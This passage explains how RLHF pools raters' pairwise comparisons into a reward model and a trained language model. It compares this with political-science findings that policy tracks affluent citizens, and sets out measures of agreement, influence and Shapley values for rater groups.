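# Whose preferences steer AI models trained on human feedback

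## How people's ratings shape a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' output. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same request, records which one they prefer, and trains the model to give more answers like it. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and other leading developers have since used it for their chatbots. The judgments come from many people, who often disagree, and training merges their choices into a single model that everybody uses.

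Some of those people may have far more influence on the model than others. Political scientists have argued for two decades about whether laws and programs follow what affluent citizens want, and whether the available data can answer that question. Asking the same question about an AI model requires knowing how training uses each person's choices.

Here, a rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's answers is used in training, whether a paid worker or a user who clicks on the better of two replies. A rater group is a set of raters who have similar preferences or share a trait such as country, sex, political party or income.

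### Two answers and one choice

Before people rate a model's answers, the developer trains it on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a text well but is bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only this initial training, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, answered in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's terms.

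The classic method for that further training comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, known as demonstrations, and OpenAI trained the network to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors compared answers the network had generated, and OpenAI used their choices to train a second network to score answers. Finally, OpenAI trained the first network to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

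The InstructGPT paper includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose the model, after the first step, generates two answers to it. Answer A is a brisk list of suggestions, such as asking for a new project, finding a mentor or taking a course. Answer B opens with some sympathy and spends most of its five ideas on whether to leave the job. A rater reads both and picks A. A comparison is one rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. This one enters the training data as the text of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

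The training data usually leaves out the rater's reasons and the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a simple choice between two answers before training on it. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which saved effort because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. One rater saw the career prompt, while the other raters worked on different prompts.

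### Pooling the choices into a score

Developers usually build the second network, the reward model, from a copy of the language model, changing the last layer so that it outputs a single number, the reward. The reward model must be able to score any answer, including the vast majority that no rater will ever see.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(y) is the reward of answer y and r(z) the reward of answer z, then

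P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

In words, the chance that a rater picks y over z depends only on how far y's reward is above z's. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is one half. As y's reward rises relative to z's, the chance approaches one but never reaches it. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the chance, because the differences stay the same.

If 100 raters judged the career answers and 60 picked A while 40 picked B, the formula could be run backwards to find the gap that fits. Setting the probability to 0.6 and rearranging gives exp(gap) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A 90/10 split would give a gap of ln(9), or about 2.2. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other.

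Developers adjust the reward model in small steps until the choices in the data are as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison pulls the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down, and the pull is stronger when the choice was less expected. When A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, the formula gives A a 60 percent chance of being chosen, so a rater who picks A widens the gap with a pull of 0.4, while a rater who picks B narrows it with a pull of 0.6. If 60 of 100 raters pick A and the rest pick B, the pulls total 24 in each direction and the gap stays at 0.41.

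So the 40 raters who liked B have had an effect. Without them the gap would have kept growing. What they have not done is change the order: A still scores higher than B. (With many candidate answers the order follows each answer's Borda score, its chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.)

In real data, the split arises across prompts rather than within one. One rater prefers a brisk list of career tips, another prefers a sympathetic reply about a failed exam, and a third prefers a brisk reply about insomnia. The reward model, a network, has to fit all these choices at once, and it ends up encoding roughly how often raters chose brisk replies over sympathetic ones in similar cases. A choice about exams can therefore change the score of an answer about careers.

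### From score to behavior

Raters take no part in the third step. The language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. At this stage, the raters' preferences affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

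Developers also hold the model back. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting behavior, partly because the reward model is only accurate for answers fairly like those it was trained on. With the penalty included, the best possible outcome of training has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on:

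probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(k · r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after multiplying, one rescales so that the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to one. Each answer begins with the probability it had before this step, and the reward then multiplies that probability up or down. The number k is the optimization strength, how hard training pushes the model toward high-reward answers and away from its starting behavior. At k = 0 nothing changes. (The literature writes the formula with a β, and not consistently. In Lambert's book and in the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, β is 1/k, so a larger β means weaker optimization. Other authors use β for k itself.)

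In the career example, with k = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.41), which is 1.5. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, it now gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, counting only those two, which matches the raters' split. A larger k would exaggerate their majority. If the model instead started out twice as likely to give B, training with k = 1 lowers the odds for B from 2:1 to 4:3, so B remains the more common answer even though most raters preferred A. The formula describes a perfect optimizer, which real training only approaches, but it shows that the result depends on the model's starting tendencies as well as the ratings.

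In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model assigns probabilities to answers given a prompt, so papers on RLHF routinely call the model "the policy". From here on, "policy" means only what governments do, as in political science, and "the trained model" means the language model produced by training on the reward.

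Some developers do without a separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Training on a reward changes each answer's probability in a known way, so a developer can calculate the reward from that change, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on the comparisons. This is much simpler, but it still pools people's preferences because the same choices go through the same formula, and the trained model's probabilities still imply a reward.

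Human comparisons are also only one part of how current models are trained. Developers still train on demonstrations, though Lambert reports that text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing there. They also use AI models as judges in place of human raters. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they reward a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct, which doesn't involve anyone's preferences. Academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones for comparisons, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models.

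Human raters still have a role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to help improve the company's models. It also says the later training aims for behavior in line with Claude's constitution, a text in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. Lambert associates training on preferences mainly with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify. If that is right, ratings probably matter most where no automatic check could supply a correct answer, which is also where people are likely to differ.

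### Raters as interchangeable

The Bradley–Terry formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so a comparison counts the same whoever made it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats training as a kind of voting, explains that the standard method rests on the assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around one underlying truth about which answer is better.

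For many prompts the assumption does little harm. If the question is what year a treaty was signed, a rater who picks the wrong date has made a mistake, and averaging over many raters removes it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree.

On the career prompt, the 60/40 split could have come about in two ways. Perhaps every rater was torn, and each would have picked A six times out of ten. Or perhaps 60 raters firmly wanted practical tips, 40 firmly wanted to talk about leaving the job, and none of them would have changed their minds if asked again. The comparisons look identical in both cases, so the reward gap is 0.41 either way. That number describes every rater fairly in the first case, but in the second each rater has a strong preference, and the weak one in the reward model is a product of averaging. Telling the cases apart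 would take repeated judgments from the same people, or at least a record of who chose what, and the standard training objective uses neither.

If the second case is possible, the choice of raters matters. Had the developer hired from a population with the opposite proportions, B would have scored higher than A, and training would have pushed the model the other way with the same apparent confidence. The number of pairs each person rates matters too. Someone who rates a thousand pairs influences the scores a hundred times as often as someone who rates ten, and the formula cannot correct for that.

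Ouyang and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how interchangeable real raters are. Pairs of contractors shown the same answers agreed about 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had been trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time.

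That small loss suggests that OpenAI could have swapped some of these contractors for others without much effect on the scores. But there were only about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They all worked from OpenAI's instructions and could ask its researchers questions in a shared chat room. Swapping people within such a team is a much milder test than replacing them with raters from another country or political party.

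## The finding that government policy follows the affluent

Political scientists who study representation also used to treat citizens as interchangeable. They compared average public opinion with what legislators or governments did, and usually found a strong connection. An average gives every citizen the same weight, so these studies could not show whether politicians paid more attention to some citizens than to others. In the early 2000s, researchers began to average opinion separately for each income group.

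They measured responsiveness, which is the slope b in

outcome = a + b × support

Support is how strongly a group favors an outcome, and b measures how much more likely that outcome becomes as support rises. If b is zero, the group's preferences have no connection with what the government does.

### Senators' votes

Bartels (2005), in *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, studied the US Senate from 1989 to 1994. A national survey had asked 9,253 citizens, at least 150 in every state, to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Bartels divided them into people with family incomes below $20,000 (31 percent of the sample), between $20,000 and $40,000 (40 percent), and above $40,000 (29 percent). His main outcome was a standard score summarizing all of a senator's votes in a two-year Congress, from −1 for the most liberal senator to +1 for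 the most conservative.

Earlier studies would have estimated one slope for all constituents. Bartels estimated three at once, one for each income group, along with the effect of the senator's party. He also multiplied each group's average opinion by the group's share of the state's sample, so that each slope measures the group's weight per person. Otherwise a group could seem to count for more because it was larger. The same problem arises with groups of raters.

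The slopes were −0.33 for the low-income group, 2.66 for the middle-income group and 4.15 for the high-income group. The low-income slope was well within the margin of error around zero. By these estimates, a high-income constituent's opinion carried about 50 percent more weight than a middle-income constituent's, and a low-income constituent's carried none. If middle-income opinion moved from as liberal as in Massachusetts to as conservative as in Arkansas, a senator's score would rise by 0.34. The same move among high-income constituents would raise it by 0.39, even though there were fewer of them.

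Bartels also looked at eight individual votes. Low-income constituents had the most at stake when the Senate voted to raise the minimum wage in 1989, but their political views had no detectable connection with how their senators voted. The views of high-income constituents had a very strong connection. On four abortion votes, the differences between income groups were smaller, and low-income opinion again had no detectable weight. Middle-income opinion had the largest estimated weight on two of the four, though the estimates were imprecise.

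Bartels acknowledges that none of this proves senators acted because of what their constituents thought. Senators were affluent, and many were very wealthy, so they may simply have shared the views of their richer constituents. Hayes also found senators consistently responsive to upper-income constituents in the Senates of 2001 to 2011, though other attempts to extend the analysis have had mixed results.

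### 1,779 proposed policies

Senators' votes are only one step in making policy, and many proposals never reach a vote. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, therefore looked at what the government did. He collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in national policy, such as raising the minimum wage, restricting abortion or sending troops to Bosnia. He checked whether each change took place within four years of the survey.

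The surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income for each question and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. For 451 questions that used the same brackets, he compared the estimates with the actual answers and found that they differed by only about two percentage points on average.

This research uses people at the 90th percentile of income to represent "the affluent". A household at that level earned about $135,000 in 2010. Gilens would have liked to study the very rich as well, but ordinary national surveys reach too few of them to measure their preferences.

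Most proposals fail, including many popular ones. Of the 240 changes that at least 80 percent of the public favored, the government adopted only 48 percent. What matters for responsiveness is whether the chance of adoption rises with support, and by how much. Since adoption is a yes-or-no outcome, Gilens used a version of the slope equation that works with odds:

log odds of adoption = a + b × log odds of support

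When support for a policy change rises from 20 to 80 percent, the odds of support go from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase, and the odds of adoption grow by a factor of 16 to the power b. Across all 1,779 policies, b was 0.31 for the poor (the 10th income percentile) and 0.49 for the affluent (the 90th), which gives factors of about 2.4 and 3.9. A change that 20 percent of the poor favored had a 23 percent chance of adoption, and one that 80 percent favored had a 41 percent chance. For the affluent, the chance rose from 17 to 45 percent over the same range of support.

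That is a fairly modest difference. But rich and poor often want the same things. Gilens found little difference by income on about half of the proposals, he wrote in Princeton University's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)*, including most of those on defense, the environment and family leave. On such questions the slopes for rich and poor will be nearly equal no matter whom the government listens to. (Likewise, if two groups of raters both prefer the answer with the correct date, a model that gives the correct date reveals nothing about which group steered it.)

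Gilens therefore sorted the policies by preference gap, the difference in support between two groups in percentage points.

| Preference gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles | Slope for the 10th percentile | Slope for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,779 policies | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Less than 5 points | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 to 10 points | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| More than 10 points (723 policies) | 0.02 | 0.46 |

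As the gap widens, the slope for the poor falls almost to zero, while the slope for the affluent barely changes. On the 723 policies in the last row, a rise in support among the poor from 20 to 80 percent is associated with a 6 percent increase in the odds of adoption, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The same rise among the affluent is associated with odds 3.6 times as high.

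The middle class did no better on the 322 policies where its support differed from that of the affluent by more than 10 points. Its slope was −0.01, against 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens found the same pattern on 192 policies where the poor and the middle class were within five points of each other and both were at least 10 points away from the affluent. The slopes were 0.03 for the poor, 0.06 for the middle class and 0.54 for the affluent.

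Gilens concludes that, under most circumstances, "the preferences of the vast majority of Americans appear to have essentially no impact" on what the government adopts. In Social Science Space's *Economic Inequality and Political Power Part 2 of 3* (2012), he added that he found no circumstances in the decades he studied in which the middle class had as much influence as the well-off. Influence here means that policy would have been different if the affluent had wanted something else. The slopes measure only an association, but he argues that most of it comes from the public's effect on policy.

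The affluent pull policy to the right on some issues but not on others. If the government had followed all income groups equally, Gilens would expect more progressive taxes, stricter regulation of corporations and a higher minimum wage, but also less foreign aid, more barriers to trade and more conservative policies on abortion and gay rights. The inequality in influence was smallest on social welfare programs, where he thinks interest groups such as the retirees' association AARP pushed for the same policies as the less well-off. It also shrank in presidential election years, though the affluent still had more influence.

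In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research and argues that sorting policies by preference gap is misleading.

### The same pattern in Europe

The United States has more economic inequality than most rich democracies, and its politics relies on private donations, but studies have found unequal responsiveness in Europe too. Researchers who repeated Gilens's analysis in Germany and the Netherlands got very similar results, according to the review *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021). In Switzerland, a study of referendum votes found that only the rich seemed to have independent influence. Studies of social spending across groups of mostly European democracies found that spending often moved against the preferences of the poor.

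A later study by the same researchers pooled the German and Dutch datasets with similar data from Norway and Sweden, covering nearly 2,000 proposed policies. It checked whether each change happened within two years. Because it used percentages instead of odds, its slopes are not comparable with Gilens's. On the 959 policies where support at the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by at least 10 points, the slope was 0.56 for the affluent and −0.06 for the poor. A 10-point rise in support among the affluent went with a rise of almost six points in the chance of adoption, while a similar rise among the poor went with no detectable change.

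In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, policy tilted less toward the affluent when left-wing parties were in power. The estimated link between a policy's adoption and the gap between affluent and middle-class support for it was about 60 percent weaker when left-wing parties held every cabinet seat than when they held none. In Norway the tilt was stronger under the left, but not on economic and welfare policy.

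The difference between left- and right-leaning governments also seems to have faded. Before 1998, left-leaning governments in these countries responded to low- and middle-income citizens about as much as to the affluent on economic and welfare policy. From 1998 on, their responsiveness was no longer distinguishable from that of right-leaning governments. This fits with many Social Democratic parties' move toward the center in the 1990s, but the comparison involves few governments and the estimates are rough.

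### Twenty-five studies together

Elkjær and Klitgaard searched for every study published between 2004 and 2020 that estimated policy responsiveness to at least two income groups. They screened 1,561 candidates and kept 25, which contained 1,163 estimates. The studies measured opinion and policy too differently for an average of their slopes to be meaningful, so the reviewers compared slopes within each statistical model and counted how often each group had the larger slope. They treated two slopes as roughly equal if they were within 15 percent of each other, and a result as ambiguous if neither group had a clearly positive slope.

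| Result | Rich compared with poor (308 comparisons) | Rich compared with middle class (232 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich ahead | about two-thirds | about 60% |
| Other group ahead | 12% | about 10% |
| Roughly equal | 5% | 15% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 14% |

The most common result, found in 32 percent of the comparisons between rich and poor, was a positive slope for the rich and a negative one for the poor. Taken literally, this means that policies became less likely as more poor people wanted them. Elkjær and Klitgaard find this hard to believe, because the preferences of different income groups usually rise and fall together. They suspect that the result is partly due to the statistical method, since almost all of these results come from models that estimate the slopes of several groups at once.

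They also compared test statistics, which measure how clearly an estimate differs from zero by dividing it by its standard error. Researchers conventionally treat a value above 1.96 as significant. The median was 2.95 for high-income groups, 2.0 for middle-income groups and 0.3 for low-income groups. Three in four high-income slopes were positive and significant, compared with half of the middle-income slopes and a third of the low-income ones. A small excess of results just past the significance threshold suggests that journals or researchers somewhat favored significant findings.

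The literature as a whole leans toward the same conclusion as Bartels and Gilens, but with much more disagreement than readers might expect from how well known their work is. Some studies found that policy responded about equally to different income groups, and a few found that it followed the poor or the middle class most closely.

Most surprisingly, the United States looked no more unequal than Europe, and on some measures less so. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that research outside the United States finds the extreme pattern, positive for the rich and negative for the poor, in about seven out of ten cases, compared with about three in ten in American research. Results for the rich and the middle class were practically the same in both groups of studies. European studies more often use the kind of model that produces extreme results,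 which may explain part of the difference. But that would not explain why lower-income citizens don't appear to do better in countries with stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics.

### Possible causes

In *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness*, a summary for the Russell Sage Foundation, Gilens finds money the most convincing explanation for why policy follows the affluent. Differences in voting and volunteering are mainly between the poor and everyone else, so they cannot easily explain why the middle class also lacks influence. Donations fit better because most come from people with high incomes. In a survey that Bartels cites, the top quarter of earners gave almost three-quarters of all campaign money and the bottom fifth gave 2 percent. However, campaign donations are much smaller in Europe, where the pattern is just as strong. If money were the main cause,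 one would also expect influence to be most unequal on taxes and other economic questions, but Elkjær and Klitgaard found no significant difference between policy areas.

Turnout is a poor explanation. When Bartels controlled for how often constituents voted, how much they knew about their senators and how often they contacted them, the difference in slope between the high- and low-income groups shrank only from 4.48 to 3.41. Of the three factors, only contact had a consistent effect.

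Political parties clearly play some part. In the American studies that Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed, Republicans responded more to the rich than to the poor in about eight out of ten cases, and Democrats in about two out of three. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, analyzed 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that the rich got their way more often from Republican senators, but only when Republican constituents agreed with the rich. Some of what looks like the influence of income may therefore be senators following their own party's voters. Yet the two parties hardly differed in how much they favored the rich over the middle class, so partisanship leaves much unexplained.

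The remaining candidate is information, which Elkjær and Klitgaard consider more consistent with the similar results across countries. Suppose a government raises spending in every recession and cuts it in every boom, as standard economics recommends. Citizens who follow the economy closely will tend to want more spending at the same times. If affluent people are better informed on average, their wishes will match changes in spending even if the government ignores them. In simulations by Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, spending exactly matched the long-run interests of the middle class, yet the usual statistics made it look as if only the rich mattered. In their data from 21 democracies, short-term changes in spending also followed the rich, while long-run levels followed the middle class.

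The European evidence on parties does not fit this explanation well, though. Before 1998, economic policy followed the preferences of affluent citizens less closely under left-leaning governments, yet those citizens presumably did not become less informed whenever Social Democrats took office.

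## Agreement with a group and influence by a group

If affluent citizens seem to influence the government only because they follow the economy more closely, they are getting the policies they want without causing them. Raters could likewise get the model behavior they want without causing it. A model might even behave just as Canadians prefer when no Canadian has rated an answer. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, Bartels (2023) argues that political scientists often misunderstand each other because they use words such as "representation" and "responsiveness" for different measurements. The same confusion can easily arise in discussions of models.

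### What each measure captures

Agreement, which political scientists often call congruence, is how closely an outcome matches what a group prefers. For a yes-or-no policy, it is the share of the group's members who got the result they wanted. If the government adopts a change that 80 percent of the affluent and 51 percent of the poor favored, those percentages are the two groups' levels of agreement, although majorities of both groups got the result they wanted.

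A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it makes sense to compare its split with the group's. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the model gives the first with probability m, and a share s of the group prefers it. Then

agreement = 1 − |m − s|

and agreement over many prompts is the average. A model that gives the first answer 70 percent of the time has an agreement of 1 with a group that splits 70/30, and 0.8 with a group that splits 90/10.

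Responsiveness, the slope b from the studies of government policy, also applies directly to models. It measures how much more likely a model becomes, across many prompts, to give an answer as the group's support for that answer rises. A steep slope does not guarantee agreement. If a model always gave the first answer 30 percentage points less often than the group would like, the slope would be 1 but agreement only 0.7.

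Influence is how much the outcome would change if someone removed or changed the group's preferences, or its ratings. A slope alone cannot establish this because something else may move both the group and the outcome, as with recessions and public spending. Bartels returns to the 21 democracies where long-run social spending seemed to follow the middle class, and finds that the apparent effect of middle-class preferences disappears once the analysis includes which parties governed each country.

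A developer can measure a group's influence over a model directly by deleting the group's comparisons and training the model again. Nobody can similarly rerun the 1990s with affluent Americans wanting something else. Bartels points out that measuring influence, unlike measuring agreement, doesn't require opinions and outcomes to be on the same scale. They weren't in his Senate study, so its data can provide evidence about influence but can't show how closely a senator agreed with anyone.

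Per-rater influence is a group's influence divided by its number of raters, like the weight per person that Bartels estimated for each income group.

Coincidental representation means a group gets what it wants only because a more influential group wants the same. This seems to be common in politics. In Gilens's data, income groups differed greatly in apparent influence but only modestly in how often they got the policies they preferred, and Bartels reports a similar pattern in Europe. Gilens and the political scientist Benjamin Page called coincidental representation "democracy by coincidence". Whether such representation is good enough is a moral question, which can't be settled by any of these measures.

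### Eighty raters and twenty

Agreement with a group and influence by that group can differ widely, as a small example shows. Group A has 80 raters and group B has 20, and each rater compares the same two answers to a prompt. Before training on the reward, the model gives each answer half the time. The optimization strength k is 1, so the trained model reproduces the overall split among the raters whose comparisons the developer uses.

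In one version, both groups favor the first answer 90 percent of the time. In the other, A still does, but B favors it only 10 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that the trained model produces the first answer.

| Comparisons used in training | A and B both favor it 90% | A favors it 90%, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 90% | 74% |
| A only | 90% | 90% |
| B only | 90% | 10% |
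| None | 50% | 50% |

When the groups want the same thing, removing B changes nothing. B has full agreement and, by this test, no influence.

Suppose 72 of the 80 raters in group A and 2 of the 20 in group B prefer the first of two answers, and the model matches the overall share by giving that answer 74 percent of the time. (Stronger optimization would push this higher.) Removing B would raise the model's rate by 16 points, to 90 percent, and removing A would lower it by 64 points, to 10 percent. Both changes come to 0.8 points per rater, so by this measure each rater has the same influence. The model still agrees more with A than with B, scoring 0.84 and 0.36 when agreement is measured as 1 minus the gap between the model's rate and the group's.

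Group B's members usually lose because there are fewer of them, as a minority does in any fair vote. The training did not treat B's raters as less important, though someone who looked only at agreement would conclude that it had.

The opposite mistake is possible when the groups want the same thing. Removing B's ratings then has no effect, but if B's raters changed their minds and favored the first answer only 10 percent of the time, the model would drop from 90 to 74 percent. Their ratings still influence the model, even though they are redundant while the groups agree. If the developer instead discards every comparison from B, the model still gives the first answer 90 percent of the time and still agrees perfectly with B, but its rate would stay at 90 percent whatever B wanted. This is a pure case of coincidental representation. Nobody could tell the two situations apart by studying the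 model's answers.

### Dividing up a shared effect

Removing A also changes nothing when both groups favor the first answer. By the removal test, then, neither group has any influence, even though their ratings together moved the model from 50 to 90 percent. This happens because the effect of removing a group depends on which other groups are present.

When groups' data is added to the training set one group at a time, the effect of each addition can depend on the order. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for this by averaging. A group's Shapley value is how much the model changes when that group's data is added, averaged over every possible order.

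If the groups agree, whichever is added first moves the model by 40 points and the other moves it by zero, so each group's Shapley value is 20, half the total. If they disagree, A moves the model up by 40 points when added first and by 64 when added second, for an average of 52. B moves it down by 40 or by 16, for an average of −28. These averages sum to 24, the change from 50 to 74 percent.

Per rater, however, this comes to 0.65 points for A and 1.4 for B, so the two groups no longer have equal influence per rater, as they did under removal. Shapley values also count the hypothetical case in which B's 20 raters are the only ones. Because the Bradley–Terry formula fits proportions, 20 raters on their own move the model as far as 80 like-minded raters would. Removal is the more natural test of whether an existing pool of raters gives some members more weight than others. Shapley values are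 better for dividing credit when several groups push in the same direction.

They also take a lot of computation, because nine groups can form 512 combinations and in principle each requires training a separate model. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a way to reconstruct the results for the combinations, and applies it to nine sources of preference data. It values each combination by how highly three existing reward models score the resulting answers. A source can therefore earn a high value by improving answers in ways that everyone likes. To find out whose opinions prevail, one would have to replace that score with something like the probability of an answer on which the groups disagree.

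### Which Americans the early models matched

Most research on whose preferences models reflect has measured agreement. An influential early example is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the choices with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

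Because the choices usually run along a scale, the researchers calculated how far one set of answers would have to move to match the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", the next choice. The answers are one step apart out of a possible three, so agreement is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. With only two choices, this method gives the same result as the formula above.

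Two OpenAI models illustrate the main finding. Davinci was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | Agreement with davinci | Agreement with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

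Davinci agreed more with poorer Americans than with richer ones, and more with moderates than with liberals. Text-davinci-003 reversed both orderings. Yet it agreed less than davinci did with every group in the table, including liberals and the rich, though the drop was smaller for liberals than for conservatives. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single choice, whereas real groups are divided on contentious questions.

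OpenAI's later models agreed best with liberal, well-educated and high-income people, and poorly with people over 65. This pattern partly resembles the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none 65 or older. The raters may have influenced the models' opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that their method cannot identify the raters, since the people and data behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

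In the same study, the models without human feedback agreed poorly with older Americans too, so the age of the raters cannot be the whole explanation. The one AI21 model that had received human feedback matched much the same groups as the models that had not.

He, Guo and colleagues (2024) found similar reasons for caution when they studied tone in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* They had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, then used automatic classifiers to compare the emotions and moral sentiments with those in tweets by American liberals and conservatives. On COVID-19, every model was closer to the liberals, including those trained only to predict text, whose lean raters cannot have caused. On abortion, the models showed no clear lean.

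He et al. suspect that the COVID-19 result comes from social media posts in the training text, where liberal views were more common. A later paper, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), cites similar evidence from Ceron et al., in which an automatic classifier judged most of the political content in models' English training data to be left-leaning. Raters may add to a model's existing lean, but its final opinions don't show how much.

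### Whose choices reward models predict

A reward model is closer to the raters because it is trained on their comparisons. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 of the Pew questions. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores to probabilities. These probabilities match those that training with k = 1 would produce in a language model that started out evenly divided among the choices.

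The level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. In a separate test with an international group of people, overall agreement ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. But the American groups ranked in a similar order across reward models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.3 for ethnic groups.

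These reward models agreed most closely with people from the American South who had less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. Santurkar and colleagues, using questions from the same source, found nearly the opposite for OpenAI's feedback-trained models.

The reward models may have learned from different kinds of people, and one of them, Starling, learned from the judgments of an AI model, so their common ranking need not come from similar human raters. The measure of agreement may also contribute to the ranking. If a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, its probabilities will be close to 50/50. Its agreement will then be about 0.95 with a group that splits 55/45 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90/10, whichever answer each group favors. A reward model with weak preferences will therefore appear to agree most with the most divided group.

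In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the PRISM dataset rather than poll questions. For PRISM, more than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models and rated the replies. For each pair of replies, the researchers checked whether a reward model gave a higher score to the one the person preferred. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs for which the reward model did so.

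The researchers tested nine reward models and nine traits. For each trait, they calculated the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

| Trait | Smallest difference in any reward model | Largest difference in any reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 |
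| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Differences by religion were the largest for most of the reward models. Chance probably explains some of this, because the gap between the best and worst groups is usually wider when there are many small groups than when there are a few large ones. But most of the differences by religion, ethnicity and location were too large for chance alone to be a likely explanation.

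Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the uneven distribution of raters around the world, many of whom work in a few countries where English is common and wages are low. They could not check this because they had no data on who rated the answers used to train the nine reward models.

Their best clue comes from two reward models that other developers had built from the same language model but trained on different comparisons. The difference by religion was 14.9 points in one and 9.9 in the other, and the difference by English proficiency was 11.1 and 6.6 points, respectively. The training data evidently mattered, but two datasets can differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as in their raters. Isolating the effect of the raters would require keeping everything else the same.

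In another test, the researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and had reward models score the answers. Answers written from a nonreligious perspective scored −6.3 on average, compared with −7.1 for Muslim and −7.2 for Buddhist perspectives. These scores may reflect how AI models imitate Muslims and Buddhists as much as what reward models favor.

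### Current models

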